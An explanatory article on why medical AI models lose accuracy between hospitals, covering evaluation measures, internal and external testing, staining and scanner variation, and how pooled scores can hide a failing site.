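# Differences in medical AI performance between hospitals

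## How a medical AI model is tested within and between hospitals

Medical AI models use a patient's images or records to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will soon develop one. A model may be less accurate outside the hospitals where it was developed, and the size of the drop varies between hospitals. For *WILDS*, a collection of data sets for studying such drops, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to detect breast cancer in small squares cut from microscope images of lymph nodes. The training images came from three Dutch hospitals. Half of the squares contained tumour, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The networks were right about 93% of the time on other squares from the same three hospitals. They averaged about 85% at a fourth hospital and about 70% at a fifth, whose slides looked the least like the others.

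Someone who had tested these networks only at the fourth hospital would have come away with a fairly good opinion of them.

### The measures, on one invented hospital

A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. During training, a computer applies the formula to data from patients whose diagnosis doctors already know, compares the output with the diagnosis, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers stop adjusting the numbers. The model then turns each new patient's data into a score, and testing means comparing those scores with the patients' actual diagnoses.

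Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The prevalence, the share of patients with the disease, is 10%. The staff choose a threshold, and the model raises an alert for every patient who scores above it. Suppose the counts come out like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No disease | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

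Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. Here it is 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89%. A program that never raised an alert would score higher, at 90%, because it would be right about 900 patients. Accuracy is most informative when the two groups are of similar size, which is why Koh and colleagues balanced theirs.

Suppose a model screens 100 patients who have a disease and 900 who don't, and it flags 80 of the diseased patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag, is 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 80 of 170, or 47%. If the staff lower the alert threshold, the same model might flag 90 of the diseased patients and 180 of the healthy ones. Sensitivity would then rise to 90%, while specificity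 would fall to 80% and the positive predictive value to 33%.

The AUC (some papers write AUROC or c statistic) does not use a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient in which the diseased patient has the higher score. The 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 pairs, so if the diseased patient has the higher score in 81,000 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

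The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.90. But doctors often read a score as a risk. If the original scores added up to the 100 cases that actually occur, the halved scores predict only 50. The halved model has poor calibration, meaning that its predicted risks don't match how often the disease occurs. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of doctors who suggest a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If their model overstates the risk, they will suggest biopsies to many men who do not need them, however well the model ranks patients.

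In a second invented hospital, only 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the model has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. It raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Accuracy is still about 90%, but the positive predictive value drops from 47% to 14%. About six in seven alerts are false, even though the model separates sick from healthy patients as well as it did at the first hospital.

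### Internal and external tests

Testing a model on the patients it was trained on overstates its performance, because the model has partly fitted chance patterns in that group. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured this effect using data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They predicted death in hospital from four real clinical variables and ten variables of random noise. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. Models fitted to small samples and tested on those same samples had AUCs ranging from 0.7 to just under 1.

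A fair test therefore needs patients whose data were not used in training. An internal test uses new patients from the sites that supplied the training data, and an external test uses patients from a site that supplied none. A site is a hospital, or a hospital system that a study treats as one unit. The medical literature uses "external" more loosely, and Van Calster and colleagues also apply it to a test on later patients at the same hospital. Such a test can detect changes over time, but it reveals little about other hospitals because the equipment and staff are mostly the same.

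Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ran both kinds of test on two of the five Dutch hospitals. They trained networks on slides from Radboud University Medical Center, holding back two of its ten slides for testing. The AUC was 0.98 on those two slides and 0.94 on the slides from Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital, so the model carried over well to at least that one hospital.

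An external test is unbiased only if the developers also avoid using the new hospital's data to choose between versions of a model. Koh and colleagues used the fourth hospital's images to decide when to stop training, which biases their 85% figure for that hospital upward. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) used only the training hospitals' images for that decision and reports 79% at the fourth hospital and 67% at the fifth. Those results come from a single trained network, so some of the difference between 79% and 85% may be due to chance.

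A common shortcut is to pool records from several hospitals, shuffle them, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Researchers often describe the second part as independent, but Collins and colleagues call that a misnomer because both parts come from the same source. Both parts reflect each hospital's scanners, staff and kind of patient, so any local peculiarity that helped the model in training will also help it in the test.

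Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that researchers trained to detect hip fractures on X-rays from several sites. On a random split of the data, it reached an AUC of 0.78. The researchers then matched the fracture and non-fracture cases in the test set on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, so that none of these could help to tell the groups apart. The AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner's make and model and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Age and falls are legitimate clues to a fracture, but the scanner's make is not, and it would be useless at a hospital that images every patient on the same machine. Relying on it had still raised the model's score on the random split.

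Data can be split by hospital instead of at random. *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling* (2025), a study of severe COVID-19, held out whole hospitals to avoid the inflated performance expected from a random split. The models' calibration was reasonable on the training data but weak at the held-out hospitals. Collins and colleagues prefer to train on all hospitals but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. This uses all the data and gives a separate result for every hospital.

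Even in a clean external test, a model can score low because the new patients are harder for any model to classify. When patients resemble one another, their risks are closer together and harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in external data. After adjustment for differences between the patients, it was 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the external patients being more alike. Koh and colleagues checked for the same problem by moving one slide from the fifth hospital into the training set. Accuracy on that hospital's other nine slides rose from 71% to 83%, so much of the loss evidently came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides rather than from their being too hard to classify.

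### Accuracy on the line

External tests are expensive, since someone has to obtain and label data from another hospital. It would help if the internal score predicted the external one, and outside medicine it often does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models on tasks such as classifying photographs and satellite images, and tested each on familiar and on unfamiliar data. They plotted every model as a point, with its internal accuracy on one axis and its external accuracy on the other. Once they had rescaled both axes, the points lay close to a straight line:

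Φ⁻¹(external accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The values a and b are constants for a given pair of data sets. For 162 models on satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation. The models lost accuracy on unfamiliar data by a predictable amount. More training data, longer training or a different design mostly moved a model along the line.

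Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical explanation for this. Each case is a point in a space of d dimensions, the two classes form round clouds of equal spread σ, and each model divides the space with a flat boundary. Moving to new data multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and shifts their centres by β in a random direction. Every model then follows a line of slope α/γ, with a deviation of the order of β/(γσ√d). When d is large, a random direction is almost unrelated to the features that any particular model uses, so the deviation is close to zero.

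The argument assumes that the displacement is unrelated to what the models rely on, which is doubtful for hospitals. If networks rely partly on stain colour and the next hospital stains its slides differently, the displacement affects a feature they use. Networks that depend on colour to different degrees should then differ in external accuracy even when their internal accuracy is the same. The results on Camelyon17, a Dutch tumour dataset and the well-known exception to the linear relation between internal and external accuracy, fit this pattern. Among networks with 95% internal accuracy, Miller and colleagues found external accuracies from about 50% to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each network did not remove the scatter. Heavy random distortion of the training images reduced it, but a good deal remained.

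*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) makes this point more generally. A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because it occurred alongside the disease in the training data, although it is not a sign of the disease. The paper gives conditions under which a change of data exposes a model's shortcuts, and shows that the line disappears under those conditions. Most popular test collections do not meet them, so a neat line on one of these collections is weak evidence that the models are free of shortcuts.

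The correlation between internal and external accuracy can also be positive for a site as a whole but negative for most of its patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Internal and external accuracy had a correlation of +0.86. Within a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 external images, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher internal accuracy tended to be less accurate on those images. The researchers used an algorithm to search for a subset with this property, so the result is less surprising than it first appears. However, the negative correlation also held for models that were not used in the search, and it did not appear in randomly chosen subsets.

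### Average loss, spread between sites, and use at one hospital

People who say that a model "generalises" may mean that it performs as well on average at new sites as at the old ones, that it performs about equally well at each site, or that a particular hospital can safely use it. These claims are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

One model for predicting death among hospital patients with COVID-19 performed very differently from site to site. Van Calster and colleagues report its results in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was a respectable 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the AUC at a new site should fall 19 times out of 20, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied more. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but the interval for a new site ran from 23 to 189. From these figures alone,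 a doctor at a new site could not tell whether the model would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or only about half.

How much performance varies between hospitals also depends on the measure. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* (2025) reports a model that its developers tested by leaving out one hospital at a time. They found no detectable variation in AUC between hospitals, but the average predicted risk fitted some hospitals much better than others. Most of this variation in fit came from one hospital with few patients, so it may be noise.

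Whether a hospital can use a model depends partly on what follows an alert. At the second invented hospital, staff must examine about seven patients to find one true case. That may be acceptable if the examination is a blood test but not if it is a biopsy, and the hospital can't decide this from the AUC. The hospital also needs enough cases of its own to measure the model's performance. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller of the two groups, diseased or healthy. With a prevalence of 2%, that means at least 5,000 patients. A test on 1,000 patients would include only 20 cases, so each one the model missed would lower the measured sensitivity by five percentage points.

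## Why hospitals produce different data: staining, equipment, protocols and patients

Before a neural network receives an image of a tumour, laboratory staff preserve, slice, dye and photograph the tissue. Many people and machines are also involved in producing X-rays and health records. Hospitals can do each step somewhat differently, so two hospitals would produce different data even if they treated identical patients. Their patients also differ, as do their rules for deciding who is ill.

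### From tissue to image

Laboratory staff first fix the tissue, usually in formalin, which stops decay by linking proteins together. They then embed it in wax and cut it into sections a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. Fixation time and section thickness both affect the final colour. Fixing tissue for too short or too long a time changes how it takes up dye, and a 5-micrometre section puts 25% more tissue in the path of the light than a 4-micrometre one.

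An undyed section is almost transparent, so nearly every laboratory makes the cells visible with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. Haematoxylin works only after it has oxidised to haematein and combined with a metal, usually aluminium. StainsFile's *Formulating Alum Hematoxylin* explains that the combination behaves as a positive ion and attaches to negatively charged parts of the tissue, such as the phosphate groups of DNA. It therefore colours the cell nuclei. Eosin is negatively charged and binds to proteins, which turns most of the remaining tissue pink. Pathologists recognise many cancers partly by their large, dark nuclei, so the strength of the haematoxylin matters.

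The strength of a haematoxylin solution depends on the recipe. Mayer's solution contains about 1 gram of haematoxylin per litre and Masson's about twenty times as much. Gill's solution alone comes in strengths of 2, 4 and 6 grams per litre, according to NSH's *H&E Troubleshooting* (2024), a training handout for laboratory staff. The nuclei are red at first and turn blue when staff rinse the slide in a weakly alkaline solution. The College of American Pathologists (2026) warns that acidic rinse water and iron in tap water can both remove haematoxylin, and that farm runoff or old plumbing can alter the water's acidity. Two laboratories using the same recipe and timings could therefore get different colours because their water differs.

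A haematoxylin bath also changes with age. Haematein keeps oxidising into products that stain poorly or not at all, as StainsFile's *hematoxylin formulae* (2022) notes, and liquid carried over from earlier slides may dilute the reagents in a busy machine. To measure the resulting variation, Dunn (2024) fixed a dye-absorbing film to glass slides and recorded how much light it blocked after staining. Dye uptake rose linearly with staining time from 15 seconds to 6 minutes. Dunn then ran the slides through three staining machines of the same model, using the same protocol in one clinical laboratory. At a single point in time, the standard deviation across the machines was 8% of the mean, about as much as variation in the film itself would produce. Over five days, the standard deviation for each machine was between 23% and 30% of the mean.

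Dunn suspects diluted reagents but did not record when staff replaced them. The film is about five times as thick as a tissue section and more sensitive to dye, so real slides probably vary less. The review *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* cites a test on tissue in which the balance between the two dyes differed by an average of 0.47% between slides from the same day and 8.32% between slides from different days. The colour of one hospital's slides can therefore change from day to day. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* found no widely shared criteria for judging a stain, so hospitals have no agreed target.

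Finally, a scanner photographs the slide. Scanners differ in their lamps, lenses and sensors, and each manufacturer's software converts sensor readings into red, green and blue values and sharpens the image differently. Most scanners then compress the file, which discards some fine detail. Pathologists adjust to these differences without much trouble, but a neural network has only the pixel values to work with, and each of these steps alters them.

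### From patient to X-ray

Patients who can stand usually go to a fixed X-ray machine, where they face the detector and the beam enters through the back. For patients who are too ill to stand, staff bring a portable machine to the bed and place the detector behind the patient, so the beam enters through the front. Because the heart lies towards the front of the body, it is farther from the detector in the bedside image. The X-ray tube is also usually closer to the patient. Both differences make the heart's shadow larger.

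An X-ray image enlarges the heart by a factor of D/(D − h), where D is the distance from the tube to the detector and h is the distance from the heart to the detector. Suppose D is 180 cm and h is 8 cm at the fixed machine. The heart then appears 180/172, or about 1.05, times its true width. If D is 100 cm and h is 16 cm at the bedside, it appears 1.19 times its true width, which is about 14% wider than at the fixed machine. Developers train chest X-ray models to detect enlarged hearts, among other findings.

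After an X-ray exposure, the manufacturer's software evens out the contrast and sharpens edges, using settings that a hospital can change. The hospital's file typically has at least 4,096 levels of grey. Research collections often reduce these to 256, and whoever does the conversion decides which part of the range keeps its detail. Radiographers also place a metal letter beside the patient to mark left or right, and its shape and position vary between hospitals. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) lists these markers among the medically irrelevant features that networks have exploited.

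The machine used can also indicate how likely a patient is to have a disease. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, for instance, the wards and the emergency department used different scanners and had different rates of pneumonia.

### From care to record

A health record contains only what staff chose to measure. Doctors often order a blood lactate test when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis. Doctors test 40 of them and 95 of the other 950 patients, so 40 of the 135 patients with a lactate result, or 30%, have sepsis. A second hospital has the same patients but tests everyone, so the figure there is 5%. A model that learnt at the first hospital to treat the presence of a result as a warning sign would overestimate the risk at the second, even if the lactate values were identical.

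The frequency of measurement can affect a model's inputs, because many models use summaries such as the highest heart rate of the past day. A patient whose nurses record the heart rate every hour will usually have a higher recorded maximum than the same patient with three readings a day, because more frequent readings are more likely to catch a peak.

Recorded times are also unreliable, because some nurses enter readings at the bedside and others at the end of a shift. A laboratory result may carry the time of the blood draw or the time of the report. If developers test a model on old records using the time of the draw, the model receives results earlier than doctors would have, so it will do worse in live use than in the test. Staff usually assign diagnosis codes after discharge, largely for billing. Two hospitals may code similar patients differently, such as pneumonia at one and sepsis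 at the other.

### Patients and labels

A referral centre receives difficult cases from other hospitals, while a community hospital treats more people with mild or early disease, so prevalence and severity differ between the two. The patients without the disease also differ. At a referral centre, a patient who does not have pneumonia may well have heart failure or lung cancer, which are harder to tell from pneumonia on an X-ray than healthy lungs are.

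The rule for deciding which patients have the disease can also matter as much as the expertise of the people applying it. Suppose three radiologists look at a faint shadow, and each has a 40% chance of calling it pneumonia, independently of the others. If one such call is enough, the image is labeled pneumonia 78% of the time. If two are required, the figure is 35%, and if all three are required, it is 6%.

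Pathologists also label the same image differently, for example when counting dividing cells (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*). *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* attributes part of the performance lost between data sets to inconsistent labels, caused by differences in either opinion or labelling procedure. Sepsis has several competing definitions, so two hospitals with the same test results can disagree about whether a patient has it.

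### Four kinds of change

Let s be the site, x the data that the model receives and y the recorded label. The joint distribution p(x, y | s) gives the probability of each combination of data and label at that site. It helps to add a quantity that nobody observes directly, the patient's true condition z, which is zero for a healthy patient and rises with severity. Then

p(x, y | s) = Σ p(z | s) · p(x | z, s) · p(y | z, s), summed over all values of z.

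The formula assumes that the label depends on the patient's condition and not on the appearance of the image. That is a simplification, because pathologists often label the same slide that the model analyses. It separates four ways in which sites can differ:

- **Appearance**, p(x | z, s): the same disease produces different data.
- **Prevalence**, the share of patients with z above zero.
- **Severity**, the distribution of z among patients who have the disease.
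- **Label meaning**, p(y | z, s): the same condition gets a different label.

Zamanitajeddin and colleagues use a similar scheme with the usual machine-learning names. "Covariate shift" is a change in p(x), "prior shift" is a change in p(y), "class-conditional shift" is a change in the data within a class, and "posterior shift" is a change in p(y | x). The two schemes don't match exactly. For example, a site with more tumours has more images of tumours, so p(x) changes even if the laboratories and scanners are the same.

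An invented model shows how the four changes affect the measures. Within each patient group, its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for healthy patients, 1 for patients with early disease and 3 for patients with advanced disease, and the model raises an alert when a score is above 1. At the original site, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, half of them at an early stage, and the predicted risks are well calibrated. Each of the other rows changes one thing from the original site.

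| Site | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 74% | 84% | 34% | Correct |
| Appearance: every score rises by 0.5 | 0.87 | 84% | 69% | 23% | Too high |
| Prevalence: 2% instead of 10% | 0.87 | 74% | 84% | 9% | Too high |
| Severity: 80% of cases early | 0.80 | 60% | 84% | 29% | Too low on average |
| Label: only advanced disease counts | 0.98 | 98% | 82% | 23% | Too high |

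In the appearance row, a new scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. But more of them cross the threshold, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A more severe change in appearance can also affect the AUC. For example, a scanner that blurred the nuclei might bring the scores of sick and healthy patients closer together, which would lower the AUC.

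A pure change of prevalence is more predictable. As the two invented hospitals with prevalences of 10% and 2% showed, it lowers the positive predictive value but leaves sensitivity and specificity alone. The AUC doesn't move either, because it compares sick patients with healthy ones whatever the size of each group. With prevalence π, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)],

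which falls from 34% to 9%. The predicted risks are wrong by a known factor. If the model was well calibrated at a prevalence of 10%, a hospital with a prevalence of 2% can multiply each patient's odds of disease by (0.02/0.98)/(0.10/0.90), or 0.18. A predicted risk of 30% then becomes about 7%. The correction works only if the sick patients are as sick as before and the healthy ones as healthy, which is seldom quite true of two real hospitals.

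Severity affects the AUC because early cases are harder to rank above healthy patients. A patient with early disease outscores a healthy patient 76% of the time, and a patient with advanced disease does so 98% of the time. The original AUC is the average of these two rates, so it falls when early cases become more common. Specificity does not change, because the healthy patients are the same.

In the last row, the hospital doesn't count early disease, and the AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.98, even though the patients, images, scores and 217 alerts are the same. A stricter definition of disease can make a model look much better without improving the model.

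### Restaining and rescanning the same tissue

Researchers can do experiments with tissue that would be difficult with patients. To compare staining, they can cut neighbouring sections from one block and send them to several laboratories, so that little else differs. They can also scan the same stained slide on several scanners to isolate the scanner's effect.

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, varied both the staining and the scanner. They studied 14 types of tumour, including sarcomas, a rare group of cancers, and tumours that resemble them. They chose one case of each type and cut 30 sections from a single block. Thirty British hospital laboratories each stained one section per case with their usual protocol. The slides were then scanned on three machines, from Leica, Hamamatsu and 3D-Histech, which gave 1,243 usable images. When the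 researchers measured the colours of the two dyes in small parts of these images, the results grouped mostly by scanner, not by staining laboratory. The Leica images formed a tight cluster, while those from 3D-Histech were widely scattered.

The study also tested seven models. Six were pathology foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on many unlabelled tissue images and then reuse for different tasks. The seventh, ResNet50, was an older kind of network. For the main test, the researchers trained a classifier on slides from one specialist hospital, the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital, and tested it on 280 more slides from that hospital and on 813 slides from 74 institutions. Average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 94% to 84% with UNI-v2, from 93% to 87% with TITAN, from 91% to 74% with CONCH-v1.5 and from 82% to 47% with ResNet50.

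Staining probably contributed to these falls. All the slides went through the same model of scanner, and when the researchers added 121 slides from the wider group of laboratories to the training set, accuracy on the 813 slides rose significantly for four of the seven models. But the 813 slides came from different patients rather than from the restained blocks, so differences in the tumours may account for some of the loss. The added slides could also have helped by including a greater variety of tumours.

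The scanner test was better controlled. The researchers took eight cases of each diagnosis, all stained at the orthopaedic hospital, and scanned every slide on all three machines. They trained a separate classifier on each machine's images and tested all three classifiers on the same Leica images. Most models did best after training on Leica images. Four of them, including CONCH-v1.5 and ResNet50, were noticeably less accurate after training on images from another machine, while TITAN and UNI-v2 lost little accuracy. These results show that the scanner affects performance. Chai and colleagues go further and conclude that it is a dominant source of lost performance, but no test measured the effects of scanner and staining on the same patients, so their data don't show that the scanner's effect is larger.

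In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, a larger study of the effect of staining alone, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) sent sections of skin, kidney and colon to 66 laboratories in 11 countries and scanned all the stained slides on one machine. For each tissue, they chose the slide with the best balance of red and blue as a reference and compared its spread of colours with that of the other slides. On a scale where 1 means an identical spread, the average overlap was 0.78 for skin, 0.72 for kidney and 0.74 for colon. Some laboratories had clearly overstained their slides and others had understained them. Because each laboratory supplied only one slide, some of the variation between laboratories may be variation between days, given how much Dunn's machines drifted within a week.

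The cleanest evidence on scanners comes from *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, by Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026). They scanned each of 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines, two of them the same model. They then used 14 pretrained networks to build classifiers for five tasks, such as predicting tumour grade and hormone receptor status. They trained the classifiers on American slides and applied them to all five sets of scans.

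The AUC was mostly similar across the scanners, though it was lower for tumour grade on the one machine with a lower magnification. The predicted probabilities were less stable. For most pairs of scanners, one machine gave systematically higher probabilities than the other for the same slides, but the two machines of the same model gave nearly identical probabilities. Agreement between the classifications of a slide's five scans ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

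This is close to the appearance row of the table, and it has a plausible explanation. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined the features that the foundation model H-Optimus-0 computes from tissue images made with the same staining protocol but different scanners. In a two-dimensional plot, each scanner's images formed a cloud of similar shape in a different place, as if changing the scanner had added a roughly constant vector δ to the features f. If a classifier computes its score as w · f + b, the new score is w · (f + δ) + b. Every slide's score moves by the same amount, w · δ, so the AUC stays the same but the number of slides above a fixed threshold changes. The classifiers in the Stockholm study were more complicated, so this argument is only approximate for them.

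Not every rescanning study found a problem. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) scanned the same prostate slides on three machines and compared the cancer grades that three models assigned. Agreement between scanners averaged between 0.91 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect, and most slides received the same grade on every machine. Most of the remaining disagreements were shifts of one grade, which lower the score only slightly because the measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size. The result is still reassuring, and it suggests that the size of the scanner effect depends on the task and on how the model was built.

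Henriksen and colleagues varied section thickness, staining laboratory and scanner together, which is closer to how two hospitals differ. For each of 2,875 patients with bowel cancer, a British laboratory stained and scanned a 4-micrometre section of the tumour, and a Norwegian laboratory stained a 5-micrometre section of the same tumour and scanned it on five machines. The researchers trained models to classify patients by expected survival. With six of the eight foundation models they tried, two images from the same patient received the same classification 90% to 93% of the time. With the other two, this happened about 86% and 80% of the time. When the classifications differed, at least one had to be wrong, because the patient's outlook was the same.

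### Why ordinary comparisons cannot separate the causes

Most studies of hospital differences test a model on data from other hospitals, without restaining or rescanning the same tissue. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) is a typical example, testing a model that identifies how a laboratory fixed the tissue. The model was right 89% of the time on slides from the Munich hospital that supplied its training data, and 81% of the time on an American collection from another Leica scanner. Its accuracy was 56% on slides from Augsburg, which used a Philips scanner, and 50% on slides from Regensburg, which used a 3DHISTECH scanner.

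The study attributes the drop to the scanners, and it may well be right, but Augsburg and Regensburg also had their own laboratories and patients. If a hospital's average score is a baseline plus scanner, staining and patient effects, each hospital adds three unknowns but only one measurement. Including more patients makes that measurement more precise but doesn't separate the three effects. Including more hospitals doesn't separate them either if each has its own scanner, laboratory and patients.

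Some overlap would help, such as two hospitals with the same scanner or one hospital with two, but patients can still differ between machines. If a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine for the sickest patients, comparing its two machines also means comparing sicker patients with less sick ones. Researchers can match patients on age or diagnosis, but not on severity if nobody recorded it. Similarly, balancing the classes in Camelyon17 removes differences in prevalence but not in stain colour or cancer stage.

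The causes also interact. *Artificial intelligence-based epigenomic, transcriptomic and histologic signatures of tobacco use* describes how a model can use the stain to infer which hospital a slide came from and then predict whatever is common at that hospital. If one training hospital has darker slides and a disease prevalence of 40%, and another has paler slides and a prevalence of 10%, a model can improve its training score by treating dark staining as evidence of disease. If the prevalence were the same at both hospitals, this shortcut would not improve the score. The harm from dark staining at a third hospital therefore depends partly on which patients the first two treated, so no single percentage of the performance loss can be attributed to staining.

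## How a pooled score can hide a failing hospital

Researchers who test a model at several hospitals often report one pooled score for all the patients. How much you can learn from it about any one hospital depends on the measure. Pooled accuracy always lies between the accuracies at the best and worst hospitals. Pooled calibration can look perfect even when the predictions are wrong at every hospital, and a pooled AUC can be higher or lower than the AUC at every hospital.

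### Weighted averages and cancelling errors

Pooled accuracy is an average of the hospitals' accuracies, weighted by their numbers of patients. If hospital s has n_s of the N patients and the model classifies a fraction a_s of them correctly, then

pooled accuracy = Σ (n_s / N) · a_s, summed over all hospitals.

Suppose a model is 60% accurate at one hospital, which has 5% of the patients, and 95% accurate at the others. Its pooled accuracy is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 95%, or 93.25%, so the failing hospital lowers the figure by less than two percentage points. Even if the model were wrong about every patient there, its pooled accuracy would still be above 90%.

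Pooled sensitivity is also a weighted average, but each hospital's weight is its share of the diseased patients. If prevalence is 2% at the small hospital and 10% at the others, the small hospital has about 1% of the diseased patients. Even if the model missed every case there, pooled sensitivity would fall by at most about one percentage point.

Real data sets can be just as lopsided. In *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) tested eight models on 46,914 patients in 27 groups, some single hospitals and others whole countries. One Mexican data set supplied 60% of the patients and 79% of the deaths, so sensitivity computed across all patients would mostly reflect that data set. The researchers avoided this by measuring performance in each group first.

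Another option is to weight every hospital equally, as *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) does for 20 hospitals that supplied no training data. This helps only if there are few hospitals. The equally weighted accuracy is 88% if the failing hospital in the example is one of five, but 93.25% again if it is one of 20. Listing each hospital's result separately would show the failure in both cases.

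Calibration errors at different hospitals can cancel out completely when the data are pooled. Suppose a model predicts 50 deaths at one hospital and 150 at another, and 100 patients die at each. The pooled data contain 200 predicted deaths and 200 actual ones, even though the model underestimated deaths by half at the first hospital and overestimated them by half at the second.

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a real case in which errors cancelled out between age groups instead of hospitals. Among 1.1 million British women, the Framingham score, a formula for the risk of heart disease and stroke, predicted only 3% more cases than occurred. But it overstated the risk for women aged 40 to 64 and understated it for those aged 70 to 74.

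### Comparing patients from different hospitals

A pooled AUC is not an average of the hospitals' AUCs, because it also compares patients from different hospitals. Suppose the hospitals together have D diseased patients and H healthy ones, which makes D · H pairs. Hospital s has a share p_s of all the diseased patients, and hospital t has a share q_t of all the healthy ones. The number of pairs with a diseased patient from s and a healthy patient from t is therefore p_s · D × q_t · H. Let A_st be the fraction of these pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Adding up the correctly ranked pairs and dividing by D · H gives

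AUC_pool = Σ_s Σ_t p_s · q_t · A_st.

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) proves this formula for any division of the data into groups. Only the terms with s = t measure performance within a hospital, and their total weight is Σ p_s · q_s. For 20 hospitals of the same size and prevalence, that weight is 5%, and the other 95% is on comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

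Doctors seldom make such comparisons. They usually decide which of their own patients to treat or examine first. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) therefore recommend measuring how well a model ranks patients within each hospital.

Comparisons between hospitals can make a useless model look respectable. Take two hospitals with 1,000 patients each. At Hospital A, 300 patients have the disease, and at Hospital B only 10 do. A model knows nothing about a patient except the hospital, so it gives everyone at A a risk of 30% and everyone at B a risk of 1%. The pairs come out as follows:

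| Diseased patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 210,000 | 50% |
| A | B | 297,000 | 100% |
| B | A | 7,000 | 0% |
| B | B | 9,900 | 50% |

The model ranks 406,950 of the 523,900 pairs correctly, counting ties as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.78. Within each hospital, the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The predicted risks add up to the actual number of cases at each hospital, so checking the totals would not reveal the problem. For a model of this kind with two hospitals, the formula simplifies to 0.5 + (p_A − q_A)/2. If the prevalence were the same at both hospitals, p_A would equal q_A and the pooled AUC would be 0.5.

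A model can often infer which hospital a patient is in, even if developers don't tell it, from a site signature. These are features of the data that show where it came from but aren't direct signs of disease, such as the colour of a laboratory's stain. Researchers found a similar effect in a pneumonia model trained on combined X-rays from Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health.

The table also shows how easily a pooled AUC can hide a failure at one hospital. Hospital B has half of the patients, but pairs within B make up only 1.9% of all pairs because B has so few cases. If the developers raised the model's AUC within A to 0.90 but it still gave everyone at B the same low score, the pooled AUC would rise to 0.94. If the model then learnt to rank the patients at B perfectly, the pooled AUC would rise by only another 0.01.

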